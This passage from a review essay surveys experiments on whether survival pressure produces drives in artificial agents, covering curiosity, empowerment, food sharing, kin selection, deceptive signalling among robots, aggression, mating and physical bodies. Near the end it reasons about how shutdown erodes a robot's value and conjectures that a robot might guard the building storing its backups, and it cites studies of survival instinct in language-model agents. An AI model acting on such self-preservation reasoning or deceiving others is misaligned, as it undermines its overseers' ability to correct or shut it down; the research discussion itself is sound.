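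Oudeyer and colleagues built in the dog's curiosity, although the order of its activities emerged. The dog could not die on the mat, and none of its three sensors measured its battery. They call their system a drive in the same sense as a drive to maintain levels of food or heat. It resembles hunger in that the dog's interest in a toy fades as it masters the toy. But no need builds up in the dog when it has nothing to learn, so a week in an empty room would not make it keener to explore.

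### Keeping options open

Empowerment, another form of intrinsic motivation, is more closely tied to survival. It measures how much an agent's choices affect what it will observe a few steps later:

empowerment = the largest possible mutual information between the agent's next n actions and what it then observes

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. When every action has a predictable result and the agent can see exactly where it is, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Suppose a robot can stay still or move one square in any of four directions. In two steps it can reach 13 squares from the middle of a large room, which gives an empowerment of log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits. From a corner it can reach only six, which gives 2.6 bits. A dead robot can reach only the square it is on, which gives 0 bits, so a robot that maximises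 empowerment avoids dying even if it isn't separately instructed to.

An empowerment agent doesn't necessarily explore, though, because it can have many options without using them. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested one in a building with four rooms, each with food in a corner. The agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food, and visited little of the rest of the building.

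### Living in order to move

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' own proposal, the maximum occupancy principle, rewards an agent for using its options. At each step the agent earns:

reward = −α × ln(probability of the action) − β × ln(probability of the resulting state)

The weights α and β determine how much the agent gains from varied actions and from unpredictable results. With α at 1 and β at 0, an agent that chooses among five actions with equal probability earns 1.61 points per step, and one that always does the same thing earns nothing. Once an agent dies, its only action is to stay where it is, so it earns nothing more.

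With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the agent's future is worth about 161 points if it can keep choosing freely. It loses at most five of those points by walking straight to the food for three steps, but it loses all the rest if it starves, so it wanders when it has energy to spare and heads directly for food when it doesn't. In the building with four rooms, it visited all four, while an agent rewarded for eating mostly stayed near one source of food. The occupancy agent also swung its pole from side to side and ran round the obstacle in both directions to escape the cat.

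Under this principle, food and survival matter because they let the agent keep exploring. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes this as an inversion of the usual view that curiosity evolved because it helps animals obtain rewards. The experiments therefore show that a preference for varied activity can lead an agent to protect its life, but not that protecting its life would give it that preference.

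The occupancy agent is also more restless than curious. Its interest in a place doesn't depend on what it has learned, so it would keep roaming a building it knew perfectly. It spent more time in a room where its moves had random effects when the researchers raised β, but less when it gave more weight to the distant future. Oudeyer's dog would have lost interest in that room because there was nothing to learn there.

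Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, measured the trade-off between exploring and surviving. Their simulated world was a grid of five squares by five, with food sources in opposite corners that were sometimes empty. An agent had to visit a source to find out whether it held food. They compared the occupancy agent with one based on active inference, Friston's account of how creatures act to reduce surprise. That agent chooses actions to minimise:

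expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk measures how far the likely outcomes are from the ones the agent prefers. This agent preferred any outcome in which it still had energy. Ambiguity measures how little the agent would learn about the food from its observations. Both were low at a food source, so the agent's interest in information gave it another reason to stay there.

The more strictly the active inference agent was set to follow its preferences, the longer it lived and the less of the grid it used. At a setting where it lived about as long as the occupancy agent, it travelled between the food sources 3.8 times per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the occupancy agent. So an agent can explore much more without dying sooner, but the agents that lived longest barely explored.

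Moreno-Bote helped devise the occupancy principle, and the test world suited it because the only unknown was whether each source held food. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote themselves expect active inference agents to explore more widely in a world with more unknowns.

### Curiosity found by search

In all these experiments, people wrote the rule that made the agents explore. Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, had a computer search for one instead. They suggest that evolution produced curiosity because exploring early in life leads to experiences that help later, and they designed their search to work the same way. It tried many short programs, each of which adjusted the rewards of an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent while the agent learned from them.

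The search found two new curiosity programs that did at least as well as published ones designed by people, in tasks that ranged from navigating a grid to landing a simulated spacecraft and controlling a simulated body with legs. This is good evidence that curiosity can gain an agent more reward over its lifetime than it loses by exploring, for the same reason that a penalty for thirst helped the hungry-thirsty agent. The evidence for a link with survival is weaker, because the search selected programs for helping agents collect reward rather than for survival, and assembled them from the kinds of parts that human researchers use.

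### When exploring is worth the risk

Exploring helps an agent survive if what it relies on now is unlikely to last as long as it needs. Suppose a robot relies on a single charger that has a 1% chance of breaking permanently each day. Once it breaks, the robot won't have enough power left to look for another. If the robot searches now, it has a 5% chance of being destroyed, but otherwise it finds a second charger that never breaks.

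| Days the robot must last | Chance of surviving if it stays | Chance of surviving if it explores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 95% |
| 30 | 74% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% |

The robot should stay at the first charger for a three-day job, but explore if the job lasts a month. If that charger could never break, the robot should stay there however long the job lasted. A robot that doesn't know where any charger is has no safe option and has to explore before its battery runs out.

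A planner that knew these odds could decide to search without being curious. A robot that learns only from its own experience could not learn to search in time, because it would not survive the first time its charger broke. It would need something that made it explore before it had evidence that exploring was useful, and selection over many lifetimes could produce that. But selection would also favour robots that lost interest in exploring once they had found enough chargers, since further trips would add risk without any benefit.

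## Do care, cooperation, aggression and mating arise among agents that must survive together?

Hunger and curiosity can be useful to a machine that lives alone, but affiliation, status, mating and parenting all involve others, so they could only develop in a machine that lives among other agents. Feeding another agent is hard to explain by a survival goal, because an agent can't run on food it gives away.

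### Sharing food

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man simulated a version of an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh when only one of them had any. One agent, the Possessor, always has food. The other, the Partner, has none and can't act. Each agent's energy is high or low. At every step the Possessor either eats, which makes its own energy high, or passes food, which makes the Partner's energy high. If an agent with high energy gets no food, its energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

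As in the foraging studies, the reward is the fall in D, the distance from the set point. Here D is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. A Possessor whose reward depends only on its own D should always eat. If its energy is low, eating restores it and passing leaves it low. If its energy is high, eating keeps it high, while passing risks a drop.

Yoshida and Man then added half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own:

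D = Possessor's D + (0.5 × Partner's D)

The average reward for the next step shows how this changes the choice.

| Possessor, Partner | Eat, own D only | Pass, own D only | Eat, coupled | Pass, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, low | 0 | −0.29 | 0 | 1.18 |
| Low, low | 2.94 | 0 | 2.94 | 1.47 |
| High, high | 0 | −0.29 | −0.15 | −0.29 |

The coupled agent feeds itself first when both are hungry, and feeds the Partner when only the Partner is hungry.

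The researchers trained agents 20 times in each of four conditions. Agents that regulated only their own energy hardly ever passed food, even when they could see the Partner's energy level. Coupled agents shared food, and both they and the Partner stayed alive for long periods. Coupled agents that couldn't see the Partner's energy passed food very often, so the Partner usually had more than it needed. Those that could see it passed food more selectively, when the Partner's energy was low.

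Seeing the Partner's need unsurprisingly made no difference by itself, because the uncoupled reward didn't depend on the Partner. Once the Possessor's energy was high, its D could fall no further, so it lost no future reward even when the run ended. A reward of 1 point per step would have given the Possessor a reason to keep the Partner alive, because the Partner's death would stop the points. But sharing food would have been an instrumental goal, and the Possessor would have had no reason to continue sharing if the run could go on without the Partner.

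In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) found the same pattern in an agent that plans its actions. Seeing the partner's state alone did not lead agents to help, but coupled agents fetched food and carried it to their partner. They stopped helping when Sanyal switched off the coupling or replaced the partner's state with shuffled values. In a one-step version of the task, the agent gave up its food only once the coupling reached about 0.91. When bodies used energy faster, coupling did not always save the partner.

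### Helping at a distance

Yoshida and Man also tested whether agents would make an effort to help. In a corridor with five positions, the food was at one end and the Partner was trapped at the other. The Possessor had to pick up food, carry it to the Partner instead of eating it, and hand it over. Only coupled agents learned to do this.

In an open field, both agents could move, eat and share. At each step, each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Without food, an injured agent died after about 300 steps. Coupled agents learned to collect food and bring it to the injured one. Uncoupled agents didn't, although either of them might need rescuing later. They had little chance of learning to return favours, because with a discount factor of 0.99, a rescue 1,000 steps away is worth almost nothing now.

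So far the agents had direct access to each other's energy levels, which animals and separately built robots would not have. The researchers therefore gave each agent an "expression", five numbers that a fixed network computed from its energy. The Possessor learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to the Partner's. In the corridor, this produced the following survival times:

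| Condition | Average steps with both alive |
|---|---|
| Sees the expression, no coupling | 356 |
| Coupled, decoder trained | 2,147 |
| Coupled and sees the expression, decoder trained | 2,625 |
| Coupled, decoder untrained | 1,628 |
| Coupled and sees the expression, decoder untrained | 1,125 |

A Partner that started at its set point would last about 333 steps without food, so the uncoupled agents were probably giving it almost none. The researchers didn't expect an untrained decoder to help, and it didn't in the simpler food-sharing task. They suggest the corridor's continuous energy levels may explain why it helped there.

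The method works only if both agents express hunger the same way. A robot that learned from its own expressions could badly misread a person or a different model of robot. The Partner also couldn't fake its expression, so the Possessor never had to decide whether to believe the Partner.

### Hamilton's rule

Yoshida and Man chose the coupling and its weight. Natural selection can produce something similar among relatives, because they tend to share the same inherited traits. The biologist W. D. Hamilton set out the condition in 1964:

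rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and b is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, r, is how much more likely than average the recipient is to carry the same inherited tendency. It is 1 for clones and 0 for random members of the population. Suppose a robot gives away charge and, as a result, has one fewer offspring while the recipient has three more. Between full siblings, r is 0.5, so rb is 1.5 and the tendency to give spreads. Between cousins, r is 0.125, so rb is 0.375 and the tendency dies out.

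It is hard to measure b and c in animals, but experimenters can set them in a simulation. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) simulated groups of eight tiny wheeled robots that pushed food items to a white wall. One output of each robot's neural network determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item or split a reward among the other seven. Each robot had 33 genes that set the strengths of its network's connections, and robots with higher scores were more likely to pass on their genes.

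The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and evolved 20 populations under each combination for 500 generations. Sharing became common whenever relatedness was greater than the cost-to-benefit ratio and rare whenever it was smaller. When the two were equal, robots shared about half the time, as they had at the start, and populations differed widely by chance.

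This is a strong test of Hamilton's rule, partly because the robots violated some of its usual assumptions. For example, Hamilton's derivation assumes that mutations have small effects, but in two treatments over 40% of mutations changed a robot's performance by more than a quarter. The experiment is weaker evidence about drives, because a robot shared its reward with the whole group at once, had no information about whether any robot was hungry, and didn't need the food to keep running.

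### Feeding the young

In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) removed the score and let agents live, reproduce and die in a world that held up to 2,500 of them. A newborn starts with 65 units of energy. Agents lose 0.1 units at each step and another 1 for each action, while an adult gains 20 by eating a plant. An agent with at least 85 units can use 30 of them to produce a slightly mutated copy of itself. Agents can also give 20 units to a neighbour they are facing. Infants can't reproduce until they are 100 steps old, and one that acted at every step without eating would run out of energy after about 60 steps.

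Offspring are nearly identical to their parents, so their relatedness, r, is close to 1. Feeding offspring should therefore spread if it helps the child more than it harms the parent. The researchers made childhood harder by giving infants less energy from plants, making their attempts to eat fail more often, or slowing their movement. They ran 20 simulations at each setting and estimated the benefit of being fed from how much longer the fed infants lived.

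Where feeding helped infants more, agents fed each other more and favoured their own young more strongly. The measure of favouritism allowed for how often parents happened to face their own offspring. For example, if 60% of an agent's feedings went to its offspring, but its offspring were 50% of the agents it faced, it would score only 10 percentage points.

The agents could see which neighbours were infants and which were their own offspring. Removing the marker for offspring weakened the link between the benefit of feeding and how much feeding occurred. Placing newborns at random locations weakened it more. A parent whose young stay close can help them without recognising them, by feeding whoever is nearby.

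Nobody rewarded parental feeding, and it did not help the parent survive, so it is better evidence that care can emerge than the coupling experiments are. However, the designers supplied the act of feeding, the marker and the conditions that made infants vulnerable. The benefit of being fed explained only about a quarter of the variation in the amount of feeding across runs.

The agents also lacked anything like a parental drive. They could see plants and other agents, but they had no memory and could not sense their own energy or their child's, so a parent could not tell a starving infant from a full one in the same position. Letting parents sense the child's energy would show whether selection can produce care that responds to need. Yoshida and Man produced such care by adding the Partner, their equivalent of the child, to the reward.

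### Cooperation without kinship

Unrelated agents can also cooperate if none of them can succeed alone. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes groups of ten robots that pushed tokens to a wall. A large token took at least two robots to move and earned every group member a point, while a small token earned a point only for the robot that pushed it. When there were only large tokens, robots evolved to push them together in all 20 populations. When there were small tokens too, unrelated robots pushed those instead. The review *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reports that related robots still cooperated on the large tokens.

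Helping can also arise when agents meet repeatedly. Suppose an agent loses 1 point by helping and gains 3 by being helped, and its partner helps only those who have helped it. The agent then comes out ahead on average by helping if the chance of a return is more than one in three. For help to be returned, the two have to meet again and the partner has to remember being helped.

Reciprocity can't get started without memory. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes simulated robots that couldn't remember the past. They evolved to help often when their partners were clones. With unrelated partners, they became good foragers that helped less than chance would predict, which means they actively avoided helping.

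### Signals and deception

A robot that signals when it finds food could save others a search, but it could also attract competitors. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put colonies of ten simulated robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and robots could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could switch on a blue light without penalty. Only eight robots could fit around the food, so attracting others led to more jostling.

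The colonies consisted of either clones or unrelated robots, and the researchers bred from either the best individuals or the best colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times for 500 generations. In three of the combinations, the blue lights helped colonies find food. For example, when the researchers bred from the best colonies of clones, robots in 12 of the 20 runs lit up near food and approached blue light. In the other eight runs they lit up mainly near poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Signalling near food worked better, scoring 260 on average compared with 197, but none of these populations switched in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed its signal before the others changed their response would have misled them.

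Useful signals evolved even among unrelated robots when the researchers selected whole colonies. They failed to evolve only when the researchers selected unrelated robots individually. Those robots tended to light up away from the food, and in 17 of the 20 runs other robots still approached the light. These colonies found less food than colonies whose lights were disabled.

This probably began without deception. Early robots lit up at random, and since they gathered around the food, most of the light was there. Approaching blue light therefore led robots to food, and a robot that lit up elsewhere could then draw competitors away from it.

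*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) followed this process more closely, again with unrelated robots. The light was most informative about the food's location in generation 16, after which robots evolved to emit less of it near food. By the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up there, but 11.2% still did so more than half the time. The information never fell to zero because fewer robots followed the light as it became less informative. A robot that occasionally lit up beside its food therefore lost less by doing so, which weakened the selection pressure against it.

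In the 2007 study, the sensors connected directly to the wheels and the light through only 30 connections, so it would be wrong to infer cunning from these results. *After 150 years of watching*, a paper on using artificial systems to study animal behaviour, makes the related point that deception can appear at low levels of complexity, so researchers comparing species should look at how complex and flexible the deception is.

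### Fighting over apples

Agents can also learn to attack each other within a lifetime of training. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), two agents collected apples, which were worth 1 point each and grew back after a delay. Each agent could fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Neither agent gained or lost points for this.

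After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer, because in both cases removing the rival gained the shooter more apples. For example, if ten apples grow while the rival is away and the two would otherwise have split them evenly, the shooter gains five. It gains none when apples grow faster than one agent can collect them.

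Agents that gave more weight to future rewards fired at rivals more often, since the payoff from removing a rival comes later. Larger neural networks also made agents more aggressive, probably because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, two "wolves" chased prey and earned more if both were close by when one caught it. There, larger networks made agents cooperate more, because hunting together was harder to learn than hunting alone.

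Leibo and colleagues show that aggression can arise without built-in hostility if a rival takes something valuable. Their agents couldn't starve and had no bodily needs, so the study doesn't show that aggression arises in the service of survival. The aggression was also a means of getting apples rather than a drive, and it didn't emerge when apples were plentiful enough.

Later simulations with language models involve survival more directly, and their results vary as much. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) found that agents that could attack or share were capable of both conflict and cooperation. *The Energy Society* (2026) cites work in which survival pressure made agents overly competitive in debates but more cooperative in a simulated society.

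### Mating strategies

In *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, Elfwing and Doya (2014) simulated the Cyber Rodents from Elfwing's earlier work on evolved rewards. Four robots at a time searched for batteries in an arena 2.5 metres across. Two robots had to face each other at close range to exchange genes. As in the earlier work, mating was more likely to produce offspring when a robot had plenty of energy, so each robot had to divide its time between feeding and finding partners.

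The conflict was clearest when a robot could see both a battery and the back of another robot. "Foragers" always went for the battery. "Trackers" followed the other robot and waited for it to turn round, if their own energy was above a certain level. The researchers ran 70 experiments of 1,000 generations each, with different numbers of batteries. The population consisted mainly of foragers in 33 experiments and mainly of trackers in 28. In the other nine, the two coexisted as distinct inherited types. Four of the seven populations that did best in their environments were mixed.

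The mixed population that the researchers studied most closely was stable at about 25% foragers, or one in each group of four. A lone forager did well because three trackers followed it while it ate. Foragers mated about ten times in a lifetime when every robot was a forager, but almost 13 times when seven out of eight were trackers. As foragers became more common, they had fewer trackers to exploit, and their advantage disappeared.

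A tracker gives up courtship for food when its energy is low, which resembles competition between drives. But the experiment doesn't show that robots trying to survive would start to mate, because Elfwing and Doya built in most of what made mating attractive. Each robot had a mating module, a successful mating earned it 1 point, the same as a battery, and genes could pass to the next generation only through mating. The program also produced the loss of interest after mating, by locking the mating module until the robot captured a battery or enough time had passed. Evolution determined how the robots weighed mating against food, and adjusted the extra rewards that helped them learn.

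### A machine on its own

In Taylor-Davies and colleagues' world, an agent that learned to maximise its own lifespan would never reproduce, because producing and feeding offspring would use energy without extending its life. A lone machine told to keep itself running likewise has no reason to develop a drive to mate or parent.

Affiliation is more likely to develop, since most robots will live among people. Suppose a household robot can recharge only when its owner plugs it in. It then has a reason to keep the owner healthy and willing to help, either because it can't run without the owner or because the owner remembers how useful it has been. Its behavior could look much like attachment. To test this, an experimenter could install an automatic charger and wait for the robot to learn that it no longer needs the owner. The robot's interest should fade if it valued the owner only as a source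 of power, but it would keep helping if its drive included the owner's needs.

Status would be useful if people or other robots gave scarce charging slots to the highest-ranked machine. Winning fights could also deter rivals, but only if they remembered who had won. Neither status nor past wins would help a machine that was alone with a charger.

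## What does a physical body add?

Most of the agents in these experiments had simulated bodies. The Nao and the Khepera were real robots, but their hunger and battery levels were simulated. When one "died", the researchers restarted it, and nothing was broken.

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his colleague Kingson Man argue that a machine might come to care about what it does if it had a vulnerable body to look after. Man later worked with Yoshida on food sharing.

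### Something at stake

A delivery robot's goals come from its designer, while an animal's goals depend on keeping its own body within the range it can tolerate. Man and Damasio argue that in animals with minds, feelings express how well the animal is doing this and help to regulate its behaviour. A machine that had to regulate its own body might therefore acquire a source of motivation, and something like feelings by which to judge its actions.

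*Self-Concern Across Scales*, by the philosopher Matthew Sims (2022), illustrates what current systems lack. A program might recognise threatening dogs 99% of the time and still do nothing to stop one from damaging it.

Man and Damasio propose starting with robots that are easier to damage, whereas engineers usually try to make robots tougher. Nerdist describes one of their examples, a stretchy electronic skin that contains droplets of liquid metal. A tear changes how well the skin conducts electricity, so the skin also works as a damage sensor.

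The proposal is that self-regulation would help machines function in a wider range of environments, and that these machines would have equivalents of feelings. Experimenters can test the first claim by measuring performance, but the second depends much more on Damasio's theory of what feelings are.

HSE University's *What Can Make Robots More Human-like?* reports a lecture in which Damasio defined feelings as mental experiences of body states that follow from homeostatic regulation. He said that the nerve fibres carrying signals from inside the body lack the insulation found in the nerves for sight and touch, and that substances in the blood can reach them. The body can therefore alter these nerves directly as well as send signals along them. An electronic skin would send readings to a processor, much as a battery gauge does, but would not reproduce this direct effect on the nerves. Damasio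 also said that nobody can fully explain how bodily processes become experiences, which makes it hard to know what an engineer would have to copy.

Man and Damasio seem to allow for this. They conclude, as quoted in Nerdist, that such robots might benefit from "acting as if they have feeling", even if they never have full inner experience.

### A network that depends on its own answers

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested the engineering claim without a robot. They trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits and let the digits it "ingested" change its learning rate, which determines how much each example changes the network's connections. The rate started at 0.005. Ingesting a digit from 5 to 9 raised it by 0.0005, and ingesting one from 0 to 4 lowered it by the same amount. Bad choices about which digits to ingest make the network worse at choosing,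 because it can't keep up with change if the rate is too low and keeps overwriting what it has learned if the rate is too high.

Suppose the network reads a digit as a 7. It simulates two versions of itself, trains both on the last 100 digits, one at a learning rate of 0.005 and the other at 0.0055, and compares their accuracy on those digits. If the version with the higher rate does better, the network ingests the 7. Otherwise it leaves the digit alone.

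The researchers then made the world unstable by swapping labels. After one swap, for example, every picture of a 0 had the label "nine" and every picture of a 9 had the label "zero", which also reversed their effects on the learning rate. With no swaps, a network with a constant learning rate was the most accurate. The self-regulating network was only slightly worse at up to about ten swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass (one every 100 digits), the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance (10% with ten digits), while the self-regulating network kept improving. The researchers ran each version 20 times and found the same pattern with pictures of clothing.

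When the researchers alternated stormy and quiet periods, the self-regulating network raised its learning rate quickly in a storm but tended not to lower it afterwards. This may be why it did relatively poorly in later quiet periods.

This is decent evidence that a network can benefit from adjusting its own learning rate. It is weaker evidence that vulnerability helps, because Man and colleagues compared their network only with networks whose rate stayed constant or changed randomly. They also needed to compare it with one that tries higher and lower rates directly, without having to ingest anything. In their published pseudocode, the rate moves in the direction the network predicted, even if it misread the digit. In a body, the effect depends on what was actually ingested, so someone who mistakes beer for coffee still gets the effects of beer.

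### What simulations leave out

A simulated robot can have a learning rate, a battery and a skin, but it usually lacks the problems of real parts. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) measured some of these problems at Columbia University. Its robots are made of Truss Links, battery-powered rods that lengthen from 28 to 43 cm and join at the ends with magnets. The study compared how fast four shapes crawled down a 10-degree slope in simulation and in reality, measuring speed in body lengths per crawling cycle.

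| Shape | Simulated | Real | Real speed as a share of simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single link | 0.355 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Triangle | 0.338 | 0.057 | 17% |
| Tetrahedron | 0.327 | 0.267 | 82% |
| Tetrahedron with a "walking stick" | 0.387 | 0.198 | 51% |

In simulation, the triangle was slightly faster than the tetrahedron. On real carpet, it was about a fifth as fast because it kept sliding back. It was also more likely to get stuck on a loose motor shaft. A robot that had learned in simulation to form a triangle when its battery was low might never reach the charger.

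Real robots also respond late. The robots in *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) receive their commands by WiFi. To prepare the controllers for the delay, the researchers trained them in a simulation where the robots carried out the previous command instead of the newest one about half the time. They also randomly varied the simulated robots' weight, friction and joints. The controllers then worked on real robots without further training, including on grass, sand and mud, although they had trained on a flat surface.

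Fatal mistakes cost much more outside a simulation, because the robot has to be repaired or replaced after each one. Yoshida's simulated four-legged forager trained for up to 150 million steps, which would take a physical robot about three months of continuous running at the same pace. Hardware also wears out during training, so the robot may finish with looser joints than it had at the start.

### How survival learning reaches hardware

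Experimenters have mostly avoided this expense by simulating the dangerous part. Elfwing and Doya gave each of their Cyber Rodents a life of 288 seconds. Even if all the robots in a generation ran at the same time, 1,000 generations would take 80 hours, and their 70 experiments would take about 233 days. They ran the evolution in simulation, relying on their earlier finding that learned and evolved behaviours worked about as well on the real robots as in simulation.

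Floreano and Mondada gave a real robot, a Khepera, a simulated need. The same robot ran 24,000 network trials, and the only consequence of a network's death was that the computer loaded the next one.

*Embodied artificial evolution* sets a stricter standard, requiring reproduction to create new physical objects and selection to eliminate them. *Real-World Robot Evolution* points out that a robot born this way may inherit a body and a controller that don't match. For example, it may have a limb that its controller can't move. The Khepera never had this problem. A newborn robot would have to learn to use its body soon after "birth", when it would be most likely to damage itself.

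Even in experiments about damage, researchers protect the hardware. Wyder and colleagues let their robots crawl off a ledge to see whether they could reassemble themselves, but kept the drop to 30 cm so that the links would separate without breaking. This is sensible when each link costs more than $200, but it means that the robots faced little risk of lasting damage. None of these experiments let a robot learn what was dangerous by being destroyed.

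### A machine's own needs

A robot that had to look after itself would have different needs from a human's. Candia-Rivera lists energy, heat, mechanical load and strain on the motors among the quantities a machine might regulate. He adds that a reading counts as interoception only if it affects what the machine does. A motor temperature that the robot only logs for the repair team would not count.

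In *Cognition-inspired homeostasis can balance conflicting needs in robots* (2018), a robot has two needs, battery charge and temperature. It keeps a small table with a row for each need and a column each for red, green and blue light. If it finds a charger under a blue light, it puts a 1 where "charge" and "blue" meet, and can use the association later. In tests in simulation and on a real robot, the controller kept the battery charged while the robot went elsewhere to get warm, and when the charger was in a hot area that the robot otherwise had reason to avoid.

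This conflict depends on the robot's parts, though it seems familiar because people also have to choose between comfort and food. If the robot's motors ran cool, using the hot charger would cause no conflict, and a solar-powered robot might have to seek out heat.

The rate at which a body uses energy also matters, but a slower rate doesn't necessarily make an agent explore. *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023) tested agents with different rates of battery use in the same environment, with the same reward for staying near their set point. The agent whose battery drained fastest had the hardest time learning. The agent with a slow drain had enough energy to explore, but it stayed near the charging stations because the reward its designers had defined was highest there.

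Wear is the least human of these needs. Skin heals and a battery recharges, but a worn gear stays worn until someone replaces it. If a gearbox lasts 10,000 trips, each trip uses up some of the robot's remaining life, and the robot can't restore it on its own. A state that grows with wear could never subside, so it wouldn't meet the definition of a drive. The robot would do best to move sparingly, which might look like laziness or old age. If it could fit a new gearbox, wear would become more like hunger, and the robot would have a reason to look for spare parts. No experiment described here has tested these predictions, but they follow from the same calculation that makes a meal valuable to a starving agent.

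### Robots that absorb parts or survive being cut up

Truss Links can already pick up spare parts. Wyder and colleagues started with six separate links. Three formed a triangle and three formed a star, then the two shapes joined and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick. This made it 66.5% faster on a slope, because it took shorter but more frequent steps.

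In another experiment, the tetrahedron's walking stick had a low battery. The tetrahedron attached itself to a replacement link, the old link let go and rolled away, and the tetrahedron walked off with the new one. A person at a keyboard controlled the links in every physical experiment, sometimes by starting a prepared sequence of movements. The links had no sensors for finding each other, and they let go at low charge because of a fixed rule. The behavior is therefore not evidence that the robot knew what it needed.

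Some of the growth doesn't require an operator. When the researchers gave six simulated links random commands for 20 minutes, the links formed the flat shape that comes before the tetrahedron in 44.3% of 2,000 runs. They never formed the tetrahedron, which had taken the human operator dozens of attempts. Magnets, a slope and a favourable starting position produced much of the growth that an observer might attribute to appetite.

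Yu and colleagues at Northwestern University built robots that can keep moving after losing most of their bodies. Each module is a pair of rods joined by a motorised ball. It has its own battery and processor, and can roll, turn and jump alone. Up to five modules can be joined into a larger robot. A search program tested body designs in simulation, trained a controller for each, and favoured those that moved well and efficiently. The researchers built three of these designs and a four-legged one of their own.

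They used their own four-legged design for the damage tests. They first trained controllers for various kinds of amputation, then trained a single controller to imitate all of them. With this controller, the intact robot walked as fast as it had with the original one. The robot also kept moving after they removed combinations of modules that were absent from the training.

The robot's controller had learned only to walk, though Happy Mag's *This is what you get when you ask AI* describes a machine that "refuses to quit". The controller's inputs were the robot's orientation, joint movements and recent commands, so it couldn't sense a low battery. The robot kept walking when damaged, whereas an injured animal often rests to protect what it has left. The robot also couldn't reattach a lost leg, because people bolt the modules together by hand.

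This differs from learning after an injury. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* describes research on robots that recover from hardware damage by quickly searching for a new way to move. Even this search requires only a measure of how well the robot is moving, so the robot doesn't need to care whether it survives.

### Backups, pauses and death

It's unclear what survival means for a machine like this. Sims notes that artificial agents don't age or die as organisms do. He thinks that self-concern, the tendency to bring about states that keep oneself going, requires the parts of a body to share a common fate to some degree. A human heart and liver do, since neither lasts long without the other. Yu's modules share a common fate much less, because each has its own battery and can roll away if the rest of the robot fails. A body can still survive having its parts replaced, as human bodies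 do when they replace cells.

An empty battery doesn't have to be fatal either. The "dead" Truss Link would presumably work again after charging. Whether a robot has any reason to avoid such a pause depends on how its designer counts the time spent paused. Suppose the robot earns 1 point per step while running, with a discount factor of 0.99, so that running forever is worth 100 points. A pause of 100 steps reduces that value to about 37 points if discounting continues during the pause, and leaves it unchanged if discounting stops. Permanent shutdown reduces it to zero in both cases.

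How much a backup helps a robot survive depends on what has to survive. A copy of the robot's memory doesn't help if the goal is to keep a particular body running and that body is destroyed in a fall from a roof. But if the goal is to keep the memory in use, a robot with a nightly backup would lose at most a day's learning and some operating time, so it could take risks that would be reckless for an animal. If it also sent its sensor readings to the backup until the moment of impact, its successor could learn from the fall, as simulated agents learn from attempts in which they die.

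A robot with backups stored elsewhere would have much less use for fear. It might still protect its body if replacements were scarce or slow to arrive, but its caution should decline as replacements become easier to get. Backups are only useful while the computer that stores them is running, so the robot might be most protective of the building that houses that computer, even if it had never been there. These are conjectures, because the survival experiments described here gave agents one life at a time and no knowledge of copies.

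### Would a simulated battery do as well?

Almost everything known about how survival shapes drives comes from simulated bodies or simulated needs, so a physical body might seem unnecessary. A battery reading of 0.3 is the same input to a controller whether it comes from a battery or a program. If a simulation supplies the same readings at every moment as a physical body would, the controller will behave the same way.

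A physical body can still matter by changing the readings or the machinery that processes them. Walter's tortoises responded differently to light when their batteries were weak, although they had no gauge to measure the charge. Real materials have such effects whether or not the designer has thought of them, whereas Yoshida's simulated forager never weakened as it starved, because nobody had programmed it to. *Mind the matter* describes soft robotics as an attempt to exploit effects like the tortoises' by building machines from active and precarious materials instead of passive parts.

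So far, researchers have shown that physical bodies affect how well a learned behaviour works, how long it takes to learn, and which body shapes are useful. They haven't shown that a physical body produces a drive that an accurate simulation would miss. Experimenters could look for such a drive by training two copies of a robot, one with a simulated battery that only ends the run when empty, and one with a real battery that also slows the motors as it drains. If the second robot learned to rest or keep a larger reserve, they could add the same slowing to the first robot's simulated battery. If the first robot then learned to do the same, the real battery would have added an effect missing from the simulation, not a need that only hardware can produce.

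## Does a capable AI need drives in order to protect itself?

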